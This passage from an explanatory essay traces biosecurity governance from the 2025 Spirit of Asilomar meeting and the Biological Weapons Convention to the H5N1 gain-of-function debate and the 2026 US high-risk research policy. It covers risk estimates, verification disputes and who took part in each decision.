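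Organisers of a fiftieth anniversary meeting, the Spirit of Asilomar, tried to avoid both kinds of limit. In February 2025 Luis Campos of Rice University and Drew Endy of Stanford brought 300 people from six continents to the same conference centre, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*. The agenda now included biological weapons, artificial intelligence and the release of engineered organisms outside laboratories. The participants published a series of "entreaties", each of which needed support from only 10 per cent of those attending, or about 30 people. This let more views through than the show of hands in 1975, but governments can learn little from an entreaty about what the participants as a whole wanted. GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025) reported that campaigners and some academics disputed the democratic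 legitimacy of any policy proposals from the event and insisted that scientists must not regulate themselves.

### The proposed replacement

The NIH guidelines are still in force after many amendments, but NIH intends to replace them. It announced the plan in September 2025, held six regional listening sessions and some smaller meetings, and took comments online from researchers, safety officers and the public. It published a draft in its *Request for Comment* (2026) on 19 August 2026.

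The current guidelines apply to work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material. The draft would also cover natural germs that cause human disease, as well as toxins and prions, so oversight would depend on how dangerous the material is rather than on whether someone has altered its genes. NIH says the draft would cut paperwork for low-risk research and strengthen the safety committees that each institution must have. The rules would apply to all such work at any institution that takes NIH money, whoever pays for the project. A company with no NIH funding could still ignore them, as it could in 1976, and NIH has asked how it might encourage such companies to comply voluntarily.

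Comments closed on 19 October 2026. The policy would take effect six months after NIH publishes the final text, so the old guidelines should apply until at least April 2027. The City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Technology* (2022) automatically adopts any revision or substitute that NIH issues. If NIH abolishes its guidelines without replacing them, the last version remains law in the city.

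## The Biological Weapons Convention: a ban without inspections

Governments had just agreed to ban biological weapons when the biologists at Asilomar left the subject off their agenda. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, was the first treaty to outlaw an entire class of weapons. It has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union was already preparing to violate it despite having helped to draft it.

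### Why Nixon gave up biological weapons

The United States had been developing biological weapons since the Second World War. By the late 1960s its forces had several types ready for use, and in 1968 the army successfully tested them on caged animals aboard ships in the Pacific.

The public was more worried about chemical weapons. American forces were using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and in March 1968 thousands of sheep died near an army test site in Utah after a nerve gas trial. A year earlier, Matthew Meselson and three other scientists had delivered a letter for President Johnson. It urged him to end the use of chemical weapons in Vietnam and to promise that the United States would not start biological warfare. More than 5,000 scientists, including 17 Nobel laureates, had signed it, according to Kramer's *Over 5000 Scientists Ask President To Ban Chemical-Biological Warfare*.

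*The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001) collects the documents that followed. In April 1969 Nixon's Secretary of Defense, Melvin Laird, expecting more criticism, asked for a study of the whole subject. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, ordered one in May. The President's scientific advisers recommended giving up all offensive biological weapons and destroying the stocks. Laird wanted to keep only research for defence and for guarding against surprises, and State Department staff agreed.

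Meselson, who had been Kissinger's colleague at Harvard, also sent him papers. Wampler describes them as demonstrating the high risk and limited usefulness of biological weapons. But in an interview for PBS's *Plague War*, Meselson said it was a myth that anyone knowledgeable had thought the weapons ineffective at killing people. He argued that the United States already had nuclear weapons and did not need biological ones. By perfecting a much cheaper weapon, it would help many other states, and even private groups, acquire the means to destroy it. "Why pioneer it for other people?" he asked. Wiesner and York had made a similar point about a hydrogen bomb that needed no fission trigger.

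Nixon announced his decision on 25 November 1969. The U.S. State Department's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969) records that the United States would renounce every kind of biological warfare, confine its research to defence, and dispose of its stocks. It would keep chemical weapons to deter or respond to a chemical attack. Three months later Nixon also gave up toxins, which are poisons that living things produce and had not fit clearly into either category. Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons* attributes that second decision to Meselson.

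Ashton Carter, a former Secretary of Defense, said that Meselson was more responsible for the Convention than anyone else, according to Harvard Magazine's *A celebration of Matthew Meselson* (2018). The documents suggest that he had considerable help. Laird and the President's advisers were moving toward the same position, and Nixon saw a political advantage. The day after the announcement, he had Kissinger tell the White House staff that Johnson could not have achieved it. Public controversy probably explains the timing of the review, while the security argument made it easy for a president to give up a weapon without appearing weak.

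### How the Convention works

In 1969, Britain proposed a treaty covering only biological weapons. Negotiators had always dealt with these together with chemical weapons, which more countries wanted to keep. Leitenberg writes in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that Moscow opposed the idea until 1971 and then settled the final wording with Washington.

Under Article I, members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. Medicine and protection against disease count as peaceful. The article also bans weapons and equipment designed to deliver such agents for hostile purposes. Other articles require members to destroy any stocks, not to help anyone else acquire them, and to pass any necessary domestic laws. Members also have a right to share in the peaceful uses of biology.

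Under Article I, whether a germ is legal depends on its intended use. A laboratory may grow a dangerous germ to make a vaccine but not to fill a bomb. A list of forbidden organisms would have obstructed medical research and missed anything new. Article I covers genetically engineered organisms, even though biologists were only beginning to invent the technique when diplomats finished the text.

The Acheson–Lilienthal plan to take dangerous nuclear plants away from nations would hardly have worked for biology. Harris, in *Concluding Observations*, counts 15 countries with plants for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium. Laboratories and companies in far more countries handle dangerous germs. One group of exporting states controls trade in more than 125 germs and toxins.

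The disadvantage is that an accuser has to show intent. The size of a stockpile is a poor guide to this because a government can keep a small stock of germs and grow more when it wants to. As Meselson pointed out, the Convention does not even forbid building factories to make biological weapons. Defensive research makes intent even harder to judge. Nixon's memorandum allowed work on "offensive aspects" of biological agents where necessary to decide what defences the country needed.

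A member that suspects another of violating the convention can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, which may investigate. But any permanent member of the Council can veto an investigation, including one into its own conduct. In 2022 Russia became the first country to ask the Council for an investigation, alleging that the United States was supporting weapons work in Ukrainian laboratories, but only China voted with Russia.

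### The Soviet programme and the Sverdlovsk outbreak

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since the late 1920s. Around the time Nixon closed the American programme, Soviet leaders decided on a far bigger one that would use genetic engineering. In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, Zilinskas (2016) dates the start of this larger programme to about 1972, the year Moscow signed the Convention. It grew to include five military centres and nearly 50 scientific institutes and production plants, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology. The institutes and plants operated under cover of the Academy of Sciences, the ministries of health and agriculture, and Biopreparat, supposedly a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise.

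Nobody outside Russia knows exactly why the leadership did this, because the documents are still secret and the scientists who have talked were not senior enough to know. Zilinskas suggests that Soviet biology had fallen badly behind and that biologists used the military to get genetic engineering established. American conduct may also have contributed. A history by Zilinskas and Milton Leitenberg describes a "horrendous mistake", an American disinformation campaign in the late 1960s that falsely implied the United States had a secret programme (Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*).

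Wampler thinks the CIA may have added to Soviet suspicions by keeping a small stock of agents and toxins in defiance of Nixon's order. But a Senate committee revealed the stock only in 1975, after the Soviet programme had begun, so the revelation could at most have encouraged Moscow to continue.

In April 1979 people in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, began dying of anthrax. The authorities seized doctors' records and blamed contaminated meat. Statecraft's *How to Catch a Lab Leak* puts the death toll between 66 and 300. Early in 1980 Western newspapers reported an explosion at a secret military site and about a thousand deaths. American analysts then went back to satellite images and intercepted signals from the previous spring and found possible supporting evidence, according to the National Security Archive. The United States asked Moscow to explain but never took the matter to the Security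 Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

Several American allies and independent experts thought the evidence thin. Meselson, whom the CIA had asked to help assess it, found the Soviet explanation of contaminated meat plausible. The argument was still going on in April 1988, when an intelligence officer summarised a public meeting about it in a memorandum, *Soviet Explanations of 1979 Anthrax Outbreak* (Einsel, 1988). Meselson's article *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* was published alongside an appeal to both governments to open their declared defence laboratories to each other's scientists.

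The full size of the programme became known only after senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992. Britain and the United States protested to the Soviet leadership, which rebuffed them. Documents published by Hoffman (2010) show that Soviet leaders were debating the cover-up in private at the time. After the Soviet Union broke up, President Boris Yeltsin ordered an end to the programme and said publicly that it had violated the Convention. According to the Los Angeles Times (1992), he also acknowledged that military researchers had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. Meselson then led a team to the city, and they found that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the military compound.

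Moscow took 13 years to admit the cause of the outbreak and about 20 to admit the programme. The Convention's procedures contributed very little to either admission. Russian officials have since gone back to saying that the Soviet work was purely defensive. Leitenberg and Zilinskas could not rule out that Russia still keeps parts of an offensive programme, because nobody outside knows what happens in its military laboratories.

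### The attempt to add inspectors

From 1995 members negotiated a protocol that would add inspections to the Convention. By the spring of 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had a complete draft. Under it, governments would declare their defence programmes and certain other laboratories and factories. A new organisation would visit some of the declared sites at random, follow up doubtful declarations, and investigate suspected breaches.

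In July 2001 the Bush administration rejected the draft protocol. According to Wampler, the administration doubted that anyone could verify compliance, and feared that the protocol would interfere with defensive research and expose companies' confidential information. Harris notes that American biotechnology and drug companies had also opposed on-site inspections.

Some invented figures illustrate the first objection. Suppose that ten of 10,000 sites are used for weapons work. Inspectors visit every site, and they correctly flag 90 per cent of the weapons sites and wrongly flag 5 per cent of the others. They flag nine weapons sites and about 500 others, so fewer than 2 per cent of the flagged sites are weapons sites. The real false alarm rate may be higher than 5 per cent, because it is so hard to judge a biological site's purpose from its equipment.

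But governments would rarely have to choose sites at random. Suppose that spies, satellites or defectors narrow the search to 100 sites, including all ten guilty ones. The same inspectors would then flag nine guilty sites and four or five innocent ones, so two-thirds of the flagged sites would be guilty. On these figures, the draft's investigations of suspected breaches were much more useful than its random visits.

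Many scientists and arms control analysts criticised the American decision. Supporters of the protocol replied that inspections could be useful without catching every violation, because a government that expected inspectors would have to keep up a false story for years. They also pointed out that American negotiators had helped weaken the measures that the US government now called inadequate.

Iraq gave supporters of the proposed verification protocol some evidence that inspections could work. After the Gulf War of 1991, UN inspectors found that Iraq had imported far more material for growing bacteria than its hospitals could have used. In 1995 Iraq admitted to having had an offensive programme. However, the inspectors had needed four years, and they had powers over a defeated country that no government would have granted them under the protocol.

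American doubts about random visits were reasonable, but they were a poor reason to reject the whole protocol, which would at least have let members investigate a suspicious site without going through the Security Council. The administration offered no comparable substitute, and later in 2001 it tried to end the negotiators' mandate.

### What the chemical treaty has

Governments had already accepted inspectors for chemical weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997. Its inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, is in The Hague.

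| | Biological Weapons Convention | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| **Legal test** | Purpose, with types and quantities | Purpose, with types and quantities, plus lists of chemicals for closer control |
| **Permanent staff** | A handful | Several hundred |
| **Reports from members** | Annual, but with no penalty for failing to send one | Compulsory declarations |
| **Routine inspections** | None | Weapons sites and commercial chemical plants |
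| **If a member suspects a breach** | Consultation or the Security Council | Consultation or an inspection at short notice |

Under both the Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention, whether an agent is banned depends on its intended purpose. The chemical treaty still provides for inspections, so a purpose test does not in itself rule them out. Chemical weapons are easier to inspect for, though, because an army needs tonnes of them and cannot grow them from a small sample.

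The chemical inspectors have watched members destroy more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons, the last of them in 2023. They have been less successful with weapons that governments hide. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up a large stock, but investigators later concluded that its forces had carried out further chemical attacks. No member has demanded a short-notice inspection of another, perhaps because finding nothing would embarrass the accuser.

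### What the ban achieves without verification

Nearly 190 states belong to the Biological Weapons Convention, and none openly claims a right to biological weapons. Richard Guthrie, who has reported on the treaty's meetings for two decades, points out in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) that these weapons never became as widespread as many commentators had feared. He gives the Convention a major share of the credit.

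The treaty's effect is difficult to separate from other causes. Harris notes that making and spreading an effective biological weapon is still harder than most people believe, and a country with other powerful weapons may not want one. The Soviet Union's secrecy is not clear evidence of the ban's moral force either. Its leaders evidently did not want to be known as violators, but they were already embarrassed in 1938, when the defence commissar boasted that the country was "fully prepared" to use bacteriological weapons if an enemy did so first. The 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, had probably created some of that stigma.

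Meselson thinks a country can hardly ask others to stop making a weapon it makes itself. He believes many more governments would have had vigorous programmes if the United States had continued its own. Nobody can prove this, but it is plausible for governments that had no great need of the weapons and would have followed the American example. It does not apply to the Soviet government, which wanted the weapons badly enough to cheat.

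Members agreed in 1986 to exchange annual reports, known as confidence-building measures. The reports cover high-security laboratories, defence programmes, unusual outbreaks, vaccine factories and, since 1991, past weapons programmes. Until recently, fewer than half the members sent a report in any given year, and nobody checks the contents. Even so, Moscow described its past offensive programme in its 1992 report, and other governments can still cite that account against its later denials.

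### The current negotiations

Verification returned to the agenda in 2022, when a review conference set up a working group to strengthen the Convention. The group has to report to the next conference, in 2027. The group works by consensus, so any delegation can block its report.

The members hope to create two permanent bodies. One would advise on developments in science. CBW Events' *The closure of the Sixth Session and some reflections* (2025) describes how its design draws on the advisory board of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The other would help members, especially poorer ones, benefit from peaceful biology. The draft is much less ambitious on verification than the 2001 protocol. It sets out what future discussions might cover, so even a successful outcome would not establish inspections.

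By the end of the ninth session, in August 2026, delegates had agreed, at least provisionally, on 93.5 per cent of the text, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). Success is less close than this figure suggests, because a delegation may withdraw its agreement to any paragraph if the whole report fails. Iran and Russia had raised objections in earlier sessions, and in August the United States questioned references to "legally-binding" measures and objected to funding from non-members such as the European Union. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes a deep dispute over exports, in which some governments want easier access to biological materials and technology, while others insist on their right to refuse sales that might help a weapons programme.

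The group's last session began on 7 December 2026 and was due to end on the 11th. In a video message on the opening day, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said that the Convention still had no permanent scientific body and no way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026). Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, had warned in August that without an agreement the process "risks imploding". Some delegates were already asking whether a different forum might do more. Guthrie, writing for CBW Events, thought the Geneva Protocol was the obvious choice. It would suit work on investigating alleged attacks, but it does not ban countries from possessing biological weapons.

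## Engineered flu viruses and gain-of-function research, 2011 to 2026

The Biological Weapons Convention allows laboratories to work with dangerous germs for peaceful purposes. In 2011, two groups of virologists working for such purposes made new versions of a bird flu virus, and the results alarmed the American government, which had paid for the work. Gain-of-function research means experiments that give an organism new or stronger properties. Most of it is uncontroversial, and the dispute concerns the small part that could make a pathogen more dangerous.

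The virus was H5N1, which had killed about 60 per cent of the people known to have caught it but rarely spread between people. Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who had laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, separately produced versions that could spread between mammals. As *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates* explains, they wanted to know which genetic changes health officials should look for in wild viruses. Fouchier described his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011 and sent a paper to *Science*. Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

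### Whether to publish

Both papers went to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a committee of outside experts that advises the American government on research that could be misused. In December 2011 the board unanimously recommended that the journals print the main conclusions but leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments. It feared that someone might use those details to make a weapon. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* treats the episode as a leading example of an information hazard, because the danger lay in what readers might learn.

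The case for withholding the full details was that nobody can take back a published method, and that a misused flu virus could kill people worldwide. Few scientists needed the details, and the government could send them privately to those who did.

Supporters of publication doubted that the details could be kept secret. Many people had already seen the manuscripts, and the health officials and vaccine researchers with a good claim to the details worked in dozens of countries. Some of those countries had supplied virus samples and expected to share in the results. No legal arrangement existed for giving the details to only some scientists. Gregory Breit's committee had held back papers on fission in 1940, but it dealt with a small group of physicists during a war and did not have to share the papers with foreign governments.

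In February 2012 the World Health Organization brought together 22 people, most of them flu specialists or health officials, and the group favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. The American board met again in private at the end of March, when it read revised manuscripts and heard a secret intelligence briefing. This time it voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. The majority thought the revised papers would be less useful to a weapon maker, and more useful to public health, than they had supposed. They also accepted that the government had no workable way to restrict access to the details.

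Michael Osterholm, one of the six who voted against Fouchier's paper, complained to NIH that officials had arranged the meeting to produce the result they wanted. The Dutch government required Fouchier to obtain an export licence before sending his paper abroad, and he applied under protest. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* Fouchier's in June.

The board had an almost impossible task because it became involved so late. The viruses already existed and the researchers had spoken about them in public, so the board could only decide how many more people should know. A review before anyone funded the experiments would have left more choices open. In June 2007, the board had approved a plan for overseeing such research. According to *Zika Virus Focuses the Gain-of-Function Debate*, the government produced no policy from it until the H5N1 papers prompted it to act almost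 five years later.

### The researchers' pause

In January 2012, while the board was deliberating, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues defended their research but agreed to a 60-day moratorium on experiments that might make H5N1 spread more easily between mammals. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* reports that they wanted time to work out how best to handle the "opportunities and challenges" their research had created. They extended the pause and ended it after a year, when they judged that some countries had met the conditions for resuming and others were close.

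As in the moratorium before Asilomar, the people who wanted to do the experiments decided when it was safe to resume them, but this time the US government was also writing rules. In February 2013 it issued two documents on research with H5N1 and other dangerous agents. Yandell, in *Regulating Dangerous Research*, described them as a response to the controversy. Under one of them, health officials would review certain H5N1 experiments before funding them.

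### Two estimates of the danger

Until 2014 most of the argument was about terrorists and hostile states, but that year it turned to accidents. That summer the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the main American public health agency, found that it might have exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax. Forgotten vials of smallpox virus also turned up in a storeroom on the NIH campus. If leading government laboratories made such mistakes, a virus that spread easily between people might escape from a laboratory too.

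Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist then at Harvard, and Tom Inglesby, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, tried to put a number on this. In an article published in the journal *mBio* in December 2014, they multiplied three quantities:

expected deaths per laboratory-year = P(infection) × P(spread) × deaths in a pandemic

P(infection) is the chance that a laboratory accidentally infects one of its workers in a given year. It was estimated at 0.2 per cent, from American records of four infections in about 2,000 laboratory-years of work with dangerous germs. P(spread) is the chance that such an infection sets off a pandemic. It was given a range taken from epidemic models, because an infected worker may pass the virus to nobody or may start a chain of infections that health officials cannot stop. The estimated death toll is based on the assumption that the virus would infect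 roughly a third of humanity and kill between 1 and 60 per cent of those infected.

| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| **Chance of an infected worker, per laboratory-year** | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| **Chance that the infection starts a pandemic** | 5% | 60% |
| **Chance of a pandemic, per laboratory-year** | 0.01% | about 0.1% |
| **Deaths in the pandemic** | about 20 million | about 1.4 billion |
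| **Expected deaths, per laboratory-year** | 2,000 | 1.4 million |

"Expected" here means an average over many imagined years. In nearly all of them nobody would die, but in a very few the death toll would be enormous. The chance of an accident also rises as more laboratories take part. If each laboratory has a 0.2 per cent chance a year of infecting a worker, ten laboratories working for ten years have an 18 per cent chance of at least one infection.

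Fouchier replied in the same journal in 2015. He objected that the records covered all kinds of laboratories and germs, while his laboratory had been built for this work. His staff were vaccinated, handled the virus in sealed cabinets and breathed filtered air. Anyone exposed would receive antiviral drugs and go into quarantine. He lowered the probability to allow for these precautions and concluded that a virus would escape from his laboratory and begin to spread less than once in 33 billion years.

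Fouchier's estimate of once in 33 billion years is a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹¹ a year. Lipsitch and Inglesby's range for a pandemic was 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³, which is between 3 million and 33 million times higher. Combining Fouchier's probability with their death tolls reduces the expected deaths to between 0.0006 and 0.04 a year. The disagreement is therefore almost entirely about how much the precautions reduce the probability of a pandemic, rather than how many people one would kill.

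Multiplying the effects of several precautions together assumes that they fail independently. Suppose a laboratory has six barriers and each fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all six fail together once in a million times. But if a single mistake defeats all six one time in a hundred, the combined failure rate is about one in a hundred, ten thousand times higher, and making each barrier stronger hardly changes it. For example, a worker who does not notice an exposure will not report it, take the drugs or go into quarantine, so three precautions fail at once.

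Past laboratory infections are also evidence against the lower figure. In 2003 and 2004 the SARS virus infected laboratory workers in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing. In Beijing it spread to other people and killed the mother of one researcher. None of these laboratories was Fouchier's, and the outbreaks ended quickly. But a calculation that an escape is practically impossible needs much better evidence than a list of precautions because, as Weinberg argued about reactors, nobody can show that the list of possible failures is complete.

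Lipsitch and Inglesby's figure is also weak because it rests on four infections and because a well-run laboratory may be much safer than average. But even if their estimate were a thousand times too high, each laboratory would have an expected toll of between 2 and 1,400 deaths a year, nearly all among people who had never agreed to the risk. Even that toll would require a strong justification.

Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, argued that the experiments lacked an ethical justification. They relied on the Nuremberg Code, the rules for experiments on people drawn up after the Second World War, which they read as permitting a risk to life only if the benefit outweighs it and the same benefit cannot be obtained more safely. Flu experiments do not use human subjects in the ordinary sense, but a pandemic would still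 endanger people. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis, concludes that the only benefit to weigh against the risk is what the dangerous experiment adds to safer ones. Supporters replied that safer methods could not answer the same question, because only experiments with a live virus can show whether a set of changes makes it spread.

### Why the official study did not settle it

In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for gain-of-function experiments on influenza and on the viruses that cause SARS and MERS, and asked the biosecurity board for advice. To inform the board, NIH paid a consulting firm, Gryphon Scientific, about $1 million to study the risks and benefits. The draft appeared in December 2015 and ran to about a thousand pages.

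Gryphon mostly calculated relative risks, such as how much more dangerous a modified virus would be than the natural strain if both escaped. It would not give a firm probability of escape, because there were too few data on how often laboratory workers make mistakes. Lipsitch, Inglesby and Fouchier had disagreed about that probability. The study also described benefits mostly in words, so nobody could subtract the risks from them. Even perfect figures would not have settled how much danger a few laboratories should be allowed to impose on everyone else.

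The first of these gaps was practical. If laboratories had to report every accident and near miss to a central register, researchers would learn within some years which estimate was closer. In Harvey Brooks's terms, this was a question science could not answer in its present state, but it would be easier to resolve than most such questions.

The study did help narrow the dispute. It found that most gain-of-function work added little to the risk, and in May 2016 the board concluded that only a small part needed special oversight. *Zika Virus Focuses the Gain-of-Function Debate* reported that many speakers at the board's open meetings begged it for examples of experiments that scientists should or should not do. It also warned that a long moratorium would leave important work undone or push it elsewhere.

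### Review behind closed doors

The government lifted the funding pause in December 2017 and replaced it with a review. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* quotes the definition of a "potential pandemic pathogen" as one likely to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and to cause serious illness or death. If an experiment was expected to strengthen such a pathogen, a panel in the Department of Health and Human Services would weigh the experiment's risks and benefits before NIH could fund it.

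Britschgi (2025) reports in *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research* that the panel reviewed only a handful of experiments and let almost all of them go ahead unchanged. It reviewed so few partly because NIH decided which projects to send. The department also kept the panel's members and reasoning secret. The public learned only in February 2019, from a news report in *Science*, that the panel had approved flu projects by Fouchier and Kawaoka.

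*Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation* (Inglesby and Lipsitch, 2020) called for the government to publish each review before the work began and for a senior official to sign every approval. It also called for a common international approach, since a pandemic that started in one country would reach the others. The article came out on 22 January 2020, while a new coronavirus was spreading from Wuhan.

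NIH had helped pay for experiments on bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, and the department's panel had never reviewed them. Critics called this a plain failure of the rules, while NIH maintained that the experiments did not meet the definition. Nobody has established how the pandemic began. Some people think the virus came from a laboratory, and others think the evidence points to animals. Either way, Covid exposed a flaw in the 2017 definition, because it killed a small proportion of those it infected but spread so easily that the total number of deaths was enormous. The biosecurity board's 2022 draft proposals would therefore have extended reviews to pathogens with a low death rate, as Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported in the *New York Times*.

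The Biden administration issued a new policy in May 2024 that covered more experiments than the old rules. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) noted that it was still narrower than a 2023 proposal that had worried many scientists. Lipsitch gave the policy an A minus, according to Zimmer and Mueller (2024). He found it clearer than the old rules but regretted that the public would not get detailed information about risky projects. Funding agencies would still decide which proposals needed the stricter review.

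### The order of May 2025

On 5 May 2025, the day before the Biden policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order to replace it. The order ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in China and other "countries of concern" and suspended it elsewhere until the White House wrote a permanent policy. Scientists who spoke to *Science* found the wording vague and too broad. Lipsitch cautiously supported the order, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health.

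NIH then had to decide which of its projects the order covered. A June 2025 notice, which the University of Maine passed on to its researchers, required NIH to suspend every project that met the definition. In July NIH suspended 40 projects, a decision that satisfied few people. About half concerned tuberculosis, a slow-spreading disease that doctors can treat with antibiotics. Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for tuberculosis research, counted at least 22 suspended tuberculosis awards and opposed the decision "in the strongest possible terms".

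People who wanted strict rules were also unhappy with the list, because it contained almost no virus research. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University and a long-standing critic of gain-of-function work, told Britschgi that NIH staff had failed to report the dangerous virus projects they managed. He said the list should have included dozens of experiments on SARS, MERS and bird flu viruses. Ebright was guessing at the motive, but the list is good evidence that officials using the definition did not identify the experiments that had caused the controversy.

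The order set a deadline of 2 September 2025 for the permanent policy. The White House missed it by more than ten months.

### The policy of July 2026

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) is dated 20 July and was released on 28 July. It replaces the rules of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024, which relied partly on lists of pathogens. The new policy applies to any microorganism, infectious material or biological toxin that can harm people, animals, plants, food or the environment.

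It names seven outcomes. Researchers may not use federal money to:

1. make an agent more harmful;
2. weaken immunity to it or the effect of a vaccine against it;
3. make it resistant to treatments or harder to detect;
4. make it more stable or easier to spread;
5. change which species or tissues it infects;
6. make people, animals or plants more susceptible to it; or
7. bring back an agent that has been eradicated or has died out.

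An experiment with an outcome on the list falls under the ban only if it could also cause "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge of patients that overwhelms hospitals or large losses to farming. A footnote adds the creation of mirror organisms to the first outcome. Purely computational work, including the design of new agents, remains legal unless it involves a foreign country or institution of concern. The White House science office will convene a group to watch developments in AI and biology.

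How the government treats a project that could cause such consequences depends on how likely one of the seven outcomes is.

| Likelihood of a listed outcome | Treatment |
|---|---|
| **Possible, but experts think it highly unlikely** | Outside the restrictions |
| **More than trivial** | "Potential" dangerous research, which needs review before funding |
| **A substantial risk, or the aim or result of the work** | No federal funding |

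The scientist in charge of a project must make the first judgement in writing. If the work may fall in the middle row, a committee of at least five experts at the scientist's institution helps write a full assessment and a plan for avoiding the forbidden outcomes. A single national review board then considers the project and should answer within 90 days. The board checks that the work does not cross into the bottom row, and it cannot approve research that does. The agency makes the final decision on funding.

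The board will include government officials and outside experts in fields such as microbiology, law enforcement and ethics. It must publish its members' names and an annual report on its recommendations. It may check up to a quarter of the cases in which scientists declared that their work raised no concern. Agency heads can ask for a faster review, within 30 days, during a declared health or farming emergency or when the research is critical to national security.

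A scientist whose experiment unexpectedly produces a forbidden result must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Anyone who breaks the rules can lose current federal funding and be barred from new life sciences grants for up to five years. The penalty can extend to the whole institution. Grant agreements will also have to state that compliance is material to the government's decision to pay. That wording comes from the False Claims Act, under which the government can sue for several times what it paid.

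The policy's deadlines are counted from 20 July. Agencies had until 18 October to set up the board and until 17 November to issue guidance and publish a list of foreign institutions and people of concern, though one passage allows 180 days for the guidance instead of 120. Universities have until 16 January 2027 to form their committees. Nothing in the policy begins automatically in mid-November, which news reports gave as its starting date. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) says that projects suspended under the 2025 order will stay suspended until both the guidance and the board are in place. Neither appears to have been announced by early December 2026.

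### Supporters and critics

In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH director Jay Bhattacharya welcomed the first explicit American ban on dangerous gain-of-function research. He argued that some research is "too risky to pursue" and that scientists, institutions and funders must all answer for the risks they take (quoted in Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026)). He also said that funding agencies would no longer be evaluating their own work. The national board addresses the main complaint about the 2017 panel, although the same agencies will set it up and decide whether to follow its advice.

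ASM (2026), a scientific society formerly called the American Society for Microbiology, said that the policy would hold back preparations for future outbreaks. It complained of broad definitions, high penalties and an ambiguous line between dangerous and potentially dangerous research. The last complaint is hard to answer because the policy separates a "substantial risk" from a "non-trivial likelihood" without giving a figure or an example for either, even though one leads to a ban and the other to a review. Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the country should spend money on safe facilities and training instead of prohibiting useful work.

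Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, went further, telling Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, that she thought the policy was meant "to put a chill" on all research connected with infectious disease. A Chinese translation of the report, on the news site Huxiu, includes her more practical objection that scientists often cannot predict the result of an experiment, which is why they run it. The new rules require them to predict it in writing, with their university's funding at stake.

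Lipsitch, who had wanted stricter rules for more than a decade, was unsure what this policy would do. He said the ways of carrying it out "range from too permissive to too restrictive". His uncertainty seems justified, because officials who read "significant negative societal consequences" strictly could release most of the tuberculosis projects and concentrate on viruses that might cause a pandemic, but in 2025, working from a different broad definition, NIH did nearly the opposite. The policy's effect will depend largely on the guidance and on who sits on the board.

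### Who took part

| Decision | Who decided | What the public could see |
|---|---|---|
| **Publishing the H5N1 papers, 2011–12** | Advisory board, government, journals | The advice and the votes, but not the main meeting |
| **Pause in H5N1 work, 2012–13** | 39 flu researchers | Their published statements |
| **Funding pause and review, 2014–17** | Government, advised by the board | Open meetings and the Gryphon study |
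| **Reviews of single projects from 2017** | A department panel | Neither the members nor their reasons |
| **Policy of 2024** | White House, after advice from the board | Draft proposals and the final text |
| **Order of 2025 and policy of 2026** | White House, with advice from agencies | The order and the final text |

The review of 2014 to 2017 was the most open of these, and it took more than three years. Even then, most of the speakers were virologists, epidemiologists, ethicists and security specialists. No group of ordinary residents studied the question, as a group in Cambridge had done in 1976, although a pandemic virus puts everyone in the world at risk. Other countries had very little influence on the American rules.

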